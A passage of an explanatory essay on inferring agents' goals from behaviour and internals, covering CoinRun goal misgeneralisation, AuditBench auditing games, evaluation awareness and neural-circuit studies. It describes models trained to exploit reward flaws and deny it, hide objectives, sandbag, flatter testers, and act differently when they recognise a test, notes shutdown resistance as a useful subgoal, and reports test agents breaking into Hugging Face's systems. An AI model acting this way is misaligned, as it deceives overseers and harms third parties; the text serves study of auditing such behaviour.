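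The worst case for treatment 1 minus the best case for treatment 0 is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. With the treatments swapped, the difference is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. Neither difference is positive, so the observer couldn't rule out either treatment.

The agent's choice would be easier to predict if a larger share of patients had that blood pressure. If they made up 80% of the total and responded in the same way, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 80% of the new cases and treatment 0 in at most 60%, so the agent would have to choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the prediction becomes certain once the share exceeds two-thirds. Bellot and colleagues also show that observing a grounded agent in several environments where someone has fixed some of the variables can tighten the bounds.

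Past behaviour helps predict how an agent will respond to a change only if the agent knows what the change is. If it learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice it might make. An observer can also never tell from behaviour whether the agent believes its decision treats a patient differently because of, say, their sex, which would mean it thinks the same patient would have done better or worse as a member of the other group. Beliefs about harm are easier to constrain. Given the success rates among ordinary patients, the agent could believe that anywhere from none to 40% of them would recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1.

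*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support for assuming that an agent has a world model. It proves that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and doesn't show that the agent uses the model to make its decisions. Bellot and colleagues assume only that their agent behaves as if it had such a model.

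The observer can still compute bounds under weaker assumptions, but they are less informative. If the agent's beliefs about ordinary patients can be off by up to 10 percentage points in total, the worst cases in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent doesn't always notice small differences, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by a large enough margin.

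The assumption that the observer knows the agent's goal is harder to drop. A trained agent may pursue something that was only correlated with the intended goal during training, as an agent trained to fetch a coin might. Suppose the medical system pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the real one in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works. The guaranteed bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the agent's record gives no information about what it will choose.

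## Reading the goals of trained AI agents

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it on 100,000 levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. In every level the coin lay at the far right, beside a wall. An agent aiming for the coin would have done the same as an agent aiming for the end of the level, so nobody could tell from the network's behaviour in training which goal it had.

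Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but seems to use them for something other than what its trainers rewarded.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment to test their own remedy, and scored it differently. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A program that moved right and sometimes jumped, regardless of what was in the level, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The agent's score alone is therefore not good evidence that it was trying to get the coin and often failing. The difference between the two scores is too large to be chance with so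 many levels, but it could simply mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Watching individual levels was more informative. In one, the agent never stopped jumping against the right-hand wall, though the coin was visible just behind the agent.

Even this doesn't quite prove that the agent didn't want coins. It might have wanted them but recognised them only beside the end wall, where it had always seen them. The simulated pedestrians' beliefs and preferences were also hard to separate. One could test the CoinRun agent by building a copy of the end wall halfway along a level, sometimes with a coin beside it and sometimes without. If the agent stopped only when the coin was there, that would show it had wanted coins all along.

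Moving the coin in a few training levels mostly prevents the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent ran past it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a separate replication, in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to go for coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also used a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner. When they scattered the cheese over larger and larger areas around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

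### Which goal, if any

"Reach the end of the level" could mean several things, such as moving right or touching the end wall. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The network also had a second part, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic helped train the agent but didn't choose its moves. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, and would have been wrong about what it did next.

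In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In training, the agent could have been following either colour or shape. Making it choose between them showed that it usually followed colour, at least for this pair of objects.

An observer might also ask whether an agent has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for a trajectory $\tau$. In the first, the agent is pursuing some goal $R$. In the second, it is a "device" $d$, which follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. Averaging over the candidates of each kind gives

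$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is how probable each candidate seems beforehand. If the first number is larger, the trajectory counts as goal-directed. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its trajectories in the new environment are goal-directed on average but earn little reward.

A test of the method used a 20 by 20 grid in which each accessible square was a possible goal. One set of trajectories always led to the square where the goal used to be, and these were about eight million times more probable under the goal explanations than under the device explanations. Another set wandered at random until they met a memorised route, and the method gave these only a 7% chance of coming from a goal-directed agent.

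The researchers constructed these trajectories themselves, so the test shows only that the method can work. They also concede that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments. The answer also depends on which devices are on the list. The devices in the test could react only to the square in front of them. A device that knew its own position could store a move for every square and take the best route to any goal. It would be the hard-wired planner that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and no trajectory could be evidence against it.

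Armstrong and colleagues tested a remedy for training data that fit more than one goal. Their program used images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards there, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. Because there were only two candidates, a person could identify the intended goal with a single choice, by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained to satisfy both candidates at once. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

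### Thirty-six characters

The CoinRun researchers guessed the rival goals and then designed tests to separate them. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) instead trained programs to recognise an agent's motivation from many examples. Their agents were characters in a text-based dungeon game, all played by Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model. Starace and Soule assigned each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine lawful, neutral or chaotic with good, neutral or evil. They call these outlooks "belief systems", although they are not beliefs about how the world is.

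The study used 36 agent profiles. The data came from 10,338 episodes with about 1.2 million steps in all, and the researchers set aside 1,559 episodes for testing. Their classifiers identified an agent's motivation 98 to 100% of the time. The best classifier identified its moral outlook 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Starace and Soule also measured how much information the predictions carry, using

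$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the true label $Y$ before seeing the prediction $\hat{Y}$, and $H(Y \mid \hat{Y})$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The predictions removed 1.95 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about which of four equally common motivations a character has, and 0.52 of the 3.17 bits about its moral outlook.

Their explanation is that many outlooks lead to the same act. A character may help a stranger out of compassion, because a rule requires it, or to keep things in balance, but there are fewer reasons to betray the stranger. The classifier was better at identifying evil characters, averaging 43% for the three evil outlooks and 30.5% for the three good ones. It often labelled ambiguous characters "true neutral", and only 23% of those labels were correct.

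The near-perfect result for motivations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had defined the motivations by what they make a character do. The instructions for wealth began, "If it has value, you must have it." Characters motivated by speed were supposed to want items that save turns. The researchers also scored each choice by how well it suited the motivation. Taking a heavy golden idol earned 10 points for a character motivated by wealth and none for one motivated by speed, and leaving it earned the reverse. They then kept only episodes that scored at least 70% of the possible points. The classifier therefore had to learn which kinds of choice go with which instruction from episodes selected partly because the choices fit the instructions.

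This can't fully explain the gap between motivations and outlooks, since the same 70% rule applied to both, and situations that tested outlook filled 81% of the rooms, compared with 15% for those that tested motivation. But neighbouring outlooks could receive identical scores for the same action. Two characters with different outlooks could therefore behave identically and both count as perfectly in character, and no classifier could tell them apart. The 34% figure depends on how the researchers wrote and scored this game, as well as on how hard it is to infer values from behaviour. Starace and Soule acknowledge that the neutral categories may be too vague by design, and leave open whether a better classifier would be more accurate.

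The labels also describe a part that the model was playing. In one episode, a prison warden offered power to a "chaotic evil" character in return for helping to abuse prisoners. The character reported the abuse to the authorities, explaining that the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent. It scored 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Starace and Soule think that Llama's safety training probably causes such choices. An observer who called this character good would have been marked wrong, though "good" seems a fair description of what it did. Identifying a character as greedy also shows nothing about what Llama itself favours.

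The classifiers received the character's actions and also the question it asked about its surroundings before each move. The character wasn't allowed to mention its motivation, but a question about what a sceptre is worth still reveals it. But the classifiers did just as well on motivations in earlier versions of the game that had no questions.

A bigger problem appeared when Starace and Soule had other language models play the characters and ran the same classifiers without retraining them.

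| Model playing the characters | Motivation identified | Outlook identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |
| Guessing | 25% | 11% |

Starace and Soule describe all three new results for outlook as no better than guessing, although Mistral's is about twice what guessing would give. The classifier did worst on the largest model. It labelled 99% of that model's episodes "lawful good", even though another language model, used as a judge, rated the model's role-play among the most faithful. One difference in style was that the largest model's questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the model on which the researchers had trained the classifiers.

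The averages for motivation also combine very different results. The classifier still recognised at least 98% of the characters motivated by wealth, but only 6 to 21% of those motivated by safety. An observer relying on the classifier would have had no warning that it did so much worse on the second group.

New classifiers trained on the other models might do well, so this experiment doesn't rule out inferring those models' motivations from their behaviour. But training a classifier requires examples labelled with the correct motivation, which Starace and Soule had because they assigned the motivations themselves. Someone trying to learn an unfamiliar AI system's motivations has no such examples.

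### Games with a hidden objective

No agent in the dungeon had a reason to hide its motivation. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have an objective or habit and to conceal it, and another group tries to find out what it is. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to deny doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

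Four teams are too few for a careful comparison of different kinds of access, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which could play as often as they liked. They prepared 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator examined a model, made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if another language model judged any of them right. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

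In every condition the investigator could chat with the model. Some of the extra tools changed how the model produced its text:

- The investigator could write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue.
- It could have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- It could remove the chat format altogether and have the model continue a piece of plain text.

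A model trained to conceal something when answering a user may reveal it in other kinds of text. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded across all the models.

| What the investigator could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of the three tools above | about 35% |
| Chat, plus one of them with varied prompts from a second program | 52–58% |
| Chat, plus a stock of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
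| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools were still behavioural, giving the model many different inputs and collecting its outputs. This fits the earlier cases, where the choice of lamp or starting position decided what the observer could learn. The investigator used the three tools badly, so they were of little use until something else supplied varied inputs. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could remove the chat format, it never did.

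The way the researchers trained each model affected the investigator's success at least as much as the tools did. They trained half of the models on documents describing the hidden behaviour and half on example conversations showing it, using both methods for every behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess, either by showing it discreet answers or, more strictly, by also penalising revealing ones. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the less strict training, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. For the latter group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the success rate.

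Tools for reading or changing the network's internal activity helped with only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by three or four points on those that had the stricter training.

More evidence can make an investigation worse because the investigator has limited time and must choose what to follow up. In runs where it read summaries of the ready-made conversations, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have. A confession is also behaviour, and may result from the questioning rather than from a fault.

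The investigator could also have the right evidence and misread it. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The ready-made conversations showed this, but the investigator took it for an attempt to please the user.

The investigator in these games identified a pattern of behaviour. For example, one model supposedly "secretly wants" its users to become attached to it, but an investigator has the right answer if it reports that the model steers conversations towards emotional connection, whether or not anything inside the model favours that outcome. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to investigate than ones whose unwanted behaviour developed gradually in ordinary training.

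### Goals that share the same steps

When two goals require the same step, seeing an agent take that step doesn't help an observer tell which goal it has. In the maze with a solid wall, for example, the agent had to go around the wall whatever its destination. Trained agents often face the same situation, because a single step may be useful for many goals.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that cared only about chests would pick up every key it could. An agent that cared about keys for their own sake would do the same.

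The researchers then reversed the numbers, so that half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The test worked because it let the agent pursue the subgoal of collecting keys where that no longer served the final goal of opening chests. Making the holes in the frozen lake harmless would work for the same reason.

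Some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, and it is hard to build a test in which they aren't. Langosco and colleagues give the example of an AI system that prevents its operators from shutting it down. A system can do little to achieve any goal once it is shut down, so resisting shutdown is compatible with a great many goals. Behaving well can also be a subgoal. If a model expects its developers to retrain it when they dislike its behaviour, it has a reason to behave well whether or not it shares their aims.

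In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They might have been looking for the answers to the evaluation or trying to find out how its scorer worked. Breaking in would have served either purpose, so investigators couldn't tell from the break-in alone which one the agents had.

In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that the attack seemed to be motivated primarily by understanding the scorer, rather than by stealing the answers. This caution is reasonable. Messages and written reasoning can distinguish between motives that would lead to the same actions, but they are also outputs of the model, and Starace and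 Soule cite a 2023 finding that language models don't always say what they think. The agents may also have wanted to understand the scorer only as a step towards something else, such as a high score.

### When the agent recognises a test

Braitenberg's vehicles respond to light the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but a language model may pick up clues that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently because of them. Agents that try to find out how a scorer works have presumably detected that they are being scored.

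Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal. A model without one passes every test. A model with one recognises a test with probability $q$, passes if it does, and fails if it doesn't. After $n$ passes in a row, the probability of a harmful goal is

$$\frac{0.1\,q^n}{0.1\,q^n + 0.9}.$$

| Share of tests the model recognises | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
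|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | almost zero |
| 90% | 3.7% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Ten passes are strong evidence that the model's goal is harmless if it recognises half of the tests, but no number of passes is evidence if it recognises all of them. The formula also assumes that the model recognises each test independently of the others. If the same clue lets it recognise every test, a hundred tests provide little more evidence than one.

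The observer therefore needs to know $q$, but a model that conceals its goals could also conceal that it had recognised a test. One response is to make tests as similar as possible to real use, because a model that can't distinguish the two has to behave the same way in both. Another is to look for the clue the model uses to recognise tests.

Two of the behaviours in the AuditBench models depend on what the model believes about its situation. One model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is producing training data. Another gives only praise to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. This second model is a simple example of a model that treats its testers differently, although it flatters them instead of hiding a harmful goal.

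The investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone, because it had no particular reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. It did much better when it could have the model write users' messages from varied prompts. The users in these messages often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator made the same claim and saw the difference. Among the models with the easier training against confessing, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with the model that had learned from documents and 14 of 16 with the one that had learned from conversations.

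An observer faces the same difficulty with a box that changes its behaviour after a secret sequence of presses. If the observer could get the box to print the sequence, they would need only one more test. This method worked here because the model had learned the behaviour from text that included the trigger, and it reproduced that text when asked to write as a user. It may not work on a model that has learned to recognise tests from a combination of subtle clues.

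### Training history as evidence

Knowing how the CoinRun agent was trained helps us choose which tests to run. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so even before watching the agent play, we can see that it may have learned to go to the end. Someone who has only a recording of it reaching coins might never think of this.

A 2026 research proposal called developmental cognitive interpretability would use such knowledge systematically. Its proponents want to describe an agent by a few quantities that stand for its motivations, and to work out from the agent's training what those quantities should be. They would then use those quantities to predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

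Researchers have tried to infer the goals of simple agents from their behaviour in mazes, where each goal was an object with a shape and a colour. They trained each agent to find one kind of object, such as a black plus sign, and then another, such as a red circle. Afterwards they gave it a choice between two objects, often ones it had never seen in training. The agents tended to choose objects that shared a colour or shape with those they had been trained to find. For example, agents trained on red diamonds often went for other red things, while agents trained on blue crosses often went for other crosses.

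There were 24 combinations of shape and colour, which makes 276 possible pairs. The researchers found that they could summarise an agent's choices by giving each combination a score $s$, so that the agent chooses object $i$ over object $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

This is the same kind of noisy rationality that Baker and colleagues and Cao and colleagues assume. Again, the choices determine the scores only up to an added constant, but the scores predict all 276 choices, so they are useful whether or not anything in the network corresponds to them.

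The new part is a method for calculating how the scores should change during training. After fitting it to some agents, the researchers could predict the choices of other agents, trained on sequences of goals not used in the fitting, without observing those agents' behaviour.

Training records could help where behaviour in tests is uninformative. Suppose two models pass every test, one because it shares its developers' aims and the other because it has learned that passing tests is rewarded. Test results can't distinguish them, but training records might if different training produced their good behaviour. The AuditBench results support the idea that such records matter, since the same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in models trained in one way than in another.

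The method needs other agents with similar training to learn from, and the pattern in those agents has to carry over to the agent in question. Its proponents haven't yet shown that it works for language models, whose training has many more stages and far more varied material than training on two goals in a maze. The method also requires the training records. Developers have these for their own models, but an outside observer often has only the finished model and its behaviour.

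## What looking inside adds

When behaviour can't show how an agent works, the obvious next step is to open it and look. This works immediately for the $a \times b$ robot, because anyone who measures the signal between the sensor and the motor can calculate both gains. Brains and neural networks are harder, because a recording of their activity may fit several explanations, just as a track does. (In the auditing game, tools for reading a model's internal activity helped with only some of the models.)

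### A vehicle steered by living neurons

Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, built one of Braitenberg's vehicles from a Lego robot with two ultrasonic sensors, using living neurons to link the sensors to the wheels. Every five seconds, the sensor readings triggered electrical stimulation at one of two sites in a culture of cortical neurons. A computer recorded the neurons' response, worked out which side the nearest obstacle was on, and sent a command to one of the wheels.

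The computer's rule used only the order in which eight of the neurons first fired. With this rule, the robot avoided obstacles for 25 minutes without a mistake.

Marom and colleagues then imagined a neurophysiologist who can record every spike (a single firing of a neuron) but doesn't know the rule, and who suspects that the network signals the side by its overall firing rate. They counted the network's spikes in 5-millisecond steps, ignoring which neuron produced each one. A classifier trained on 80% of the responses identified the correct eye for about 90% of the rest. The neurophysiologist would probably conclude, wrongly, that the robot steers by firing rate.

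The recording shows that the network responds differently to the two eyes, but not which difference the computer uses, because both the order and the rate depend on which eye triggered the response. The classifier's mistakes are a clue, since the robot's own rule didn't produce them. But the neurophysiologist could blame them on a poor classifier, and Marom and colleagues doubt that many physiologists would look for an alternative to a theory that is 80 to 90% accurate.

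Ehud Ahissar, who reviewed the paper, suggested that the rival explanations might be like Newton's and Einstein's theories, where a suitable experiment can rule out the less general one. To simplify, suppose this robot's rule uses only two neurons, and neuron 3 fires before neuron 7 when the obstacle is on the left. An experimenter could test the explanations by swapping the two neurons' labels in the recording before the computer applies the rule. The number of spikes at each moment would stay the same, so a robot that steered by firing rate would steer as before, but this one would turn the wrong way.

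Marom and colleagues accepted that an experiment might reveal the single rule they had built into their robot. But they thought evolved brains might have no such design principle, in which case different models would perform best under different extreme conditions. Even so, an experiment like the label swap would show which signal matters under the conditions it tested.

### One rhythm from many circuits

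Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how different two neural circuits can be while producing the same activity. They modelled a circuit in the lobster's stomach nervous system that generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neurons fire in bursts, one after another. Each model had three neurons and seven synapses, which are the connections between neurons. With five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, there were

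$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

possible circuits, and they simulated all of them.

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the normal range. These circuits included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength from zero to the maximum.

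Requiring a closer match didn't narrow down the possible circuits much. Among the 534 circuits that matched one chosen rhythm to within 10% on all 15 features, most of the synapses still varied over the full range.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the 15 features contain only six independent numbers: the period, the lengths of the three bursts, and two of the gaps between them. The other nine are found by adding or dividing these. A circuit, by comparison, has 31 settings, eight for each neuron and one for each synapse. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the same general explanation, that circuits have many more settings than their output has dimensions.

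The rhythm did reveal some settings. Its period depended largely on which version of the first neuron, the pacemaker, the circuit had. Of the circuits with a normal rhythm, only 0.1% had a synapse from the second neuron to the third that was stronger than 3 nanosiemens, on a scale up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

The simulations show what is possible, but not how much real lobsters vary. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can adequately show how animals build their circuits. Measurements on real animals give some support to Prinz and colleagues' conclusion. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many of the important settings vary between animals by a factor of two to six, which is a lot but much less than the models allow.

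The recordings from the 99 lobsters show when neurons fired, so the researchers had already looked inside the animal. The firing rhythm is internal compared with how a lobster eats, but it is also the behaviour of the circuit that produces it. Inferring the strengths of the synapses from the rhythm therefore still means inferring internal settings from behaviour.

### Heating the circuit

An intervention can help at this level too, if it is strong enough. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* reports that mild warming speeds up the rhythm but doesn't change the relative timing of the neurons. More extreme heat reveals differences between preparations. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the pacemaker neurons of a crab that normally lives at 8 to 24°C and warmed them from 7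 to 31°C. Above 23°C, the pacemaker sped up in some preparations, slowed down in others, and stopped in many.

The whole circuit also fails in different ways in different animals. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* describes heating another species of crab to 35°C. In some animals the neurons fired irregular bursts, in others they fired steadily, and in others several types of neuron stopped firing. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* reports that an injury can have a similar effect.

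Heating two circuits can show that they differ, but not in which settings, because many combinations of settings might fail in the same way. *Mapping circuit dynamics* describes a more targeted intervention, in which injecting current into a network can shift the timing of its rhythm. These shifts can reveal how strongly individual neurons are connected.

The result of an intervention can also depend on the conditions. In a model circuit from *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, removing one of the potassium currents had little effect at 10°C but silenced the circuit at 25°C. An experimenter who worked only at 10°C might conclude that the circuit doesn't need this current. Marom and colleagues had this kind of result in mind when they suggested that different models could come out best under different conditions.

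### Decoding and causal use

The neurophysiologist in Marom's example could decode which side the obstacle was on from the firing rate, but the robot didn't use the firing rate. To show that an agent uses a signal, an observer has to change the signal and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

For example, an observer can decode the lamp's brightness perfectly from the bulb on the imaginary robot's shell, but unscrewing the bulb doesn't change how the robot moves.

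An intervention can also miss a signal that the agent uses. Suppose three wires carry the same signal to a motor, which follows the majority. Changing the signal on any one wire has no effect, so none will seem to matter to an experimenter who tests them one at a time, even though changing all three reverses the motor.

### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports behavioural tests, decoding and interventions on the same agent. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. Its task was to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. Before each step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly, and chose to move up, down, left or right. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by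 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

Every move the agent made on open floors was on a shortest route, compared with 67% of its moves in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this from an agent that is trying to reach the goal but finds some grids harder than others.

The agent also tended to pick up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were unnecessary, and 75% of those were towards the key, so the 75% figure is based on few moves. The agent that opened chests also collected useless keys, but this agent's instructions named its goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training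 data that keys mean progress in games.

To look inside the model, the researchers trained probes, small programs that predict something from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square from the activity just before the model started reasoning. It was right about 70% of the time, and even on the largest grids its guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average. Another probe predicted the agent's next move. It was right 42% of the time before the reasoning and 66% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing.

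The model had just read the grid, so its activity was bound to contain information about the grid somewhere. It is more interesting to ask whether the map decoded by the first probe explains the agent's mistakes, since an agent that moves the wrong way may be heading sensibly for where it thinks the goal is. The table shows how often the agent's moves were best on the true grid and on the decoded map, and how many of its mistakes on the true grid were the best moves on the decoded map.

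| Grid size | Best on true grid | Best on decoded map | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the agent's mistakes fit the decoded map, which Arghal and colleagues take as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But at every grid size, the true grid explains the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map does. On the smallest grids, 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, and on the largest, 61% were. So the agent must have had better information than the decoded map contains, and some of the map's errors must come from the probe.

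Arghal and colleagues reply that the map loses information because it includes only the most likely square for the agent and the most likely square for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the true grid did. However, with more candidates, every move also has more chances to count as right.

They then tested whether the agent uses this information. They made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was, with no move that was best in both. While the model worked on one grid, they replaced some of its internal activity with activity from its work on the other. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and replacing the activity in any one of three layers never changed the agent's move in 456 runs. Replacing the activity in all the layers at once did change it, but only at the text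 describing the grid or just before the model's answer. In a control test, where the same move was best in both grids, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

Neither result shows whether the agent uses the decoded map. The information may be spread over several layers, so replacing one layer could fail to change the answer even if the agent uses the map. Replacing every layer where the text describes the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer is almost the same as copying the other answer. Arghal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and say that establishing a causal link remains an open problem.

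### Goals that are hard to find inside

It may also be a mistake to expect a goal to have a recognisable form inside an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that two agents can pursue the same goal through completely different internal processes, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. They also argue that an agent may not contain its whole goal. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for anything yellow. Someone who looked inside the mouse would find a response to yellow but nothing about cheese, and would have to look at the maze to learn that the only yellow things in it are pieces of cheese. (They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, which is a philosophical question.)

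To support the first argument, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

This shows that raw weights are hard to read, but not that they lack the information. A network's weights determine its behaviour, so if networks trained on different tasks behave differently, their weights must differ in a way that explains it. The observer could look for the difference in behaviour by giving each network examples from both tasks, and behaviour would then be more useful than the weights. Weights are hard to read partly because different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, as at least 48 sets do in Kim and Lipson's small networks.

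The first argument is also less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues because they trained and tested their probes on the same model, though it would matter if they used the probes on another. The second argument applies to them because a probe that finds the goal square doesn't show why the model moves there.

### A test for agency

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose looking for something more basic than a particular goal. They argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, because systems with very different mechanisms can behave alike, and instead sort systems into three classes by how they process information:

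- A Class I system has no memory and responds only to its current input.
- A Class II system has memory, but the rule that turns inputs into outputs never changes.
- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of what it has done.

For Class III, they write

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t),$$

where $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ the output, $\varepsilon_t$ random noise and $\mathcal{T}_t$ the current rule. After each output, $\mathcal{G}$ produces the next rule. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough to make something an agent.

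They demonstrated the classes with three simulated devices. They gave each one an input that repeatedly rose and fell, and plotted the output against the input. A thermostat's output depended only on the present input and the position of a switch that followed a timetable. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, traced the same loop each time, because the same voltage gave different currents depending on what came before. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that drifted over time, and they took this as a sign that its rule was changing.

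These tests use only inputs and outputs, so an observer could run them without opening the device. But they can't separate Class II from Class III in general. Suppose a device multiplies its input by a gain, then lowers the gain by a tenth of the output. If the gain starts at 1 and the input is always 1, the outputs are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. We could say the device keeps changing its rule, which would put it in Class III. We could also say it always follows the same rule, multiplying the input by a stored number and then reducing that number, which would put it in Class II.

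Opening the device wouldn't necessarily settle which class it belongs to, because that depends on which parts we count as memory and which as the rule. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks as Class III, but a recurrent network whose weights no longer change has memory and a fixed rule, which sounds like Class II.

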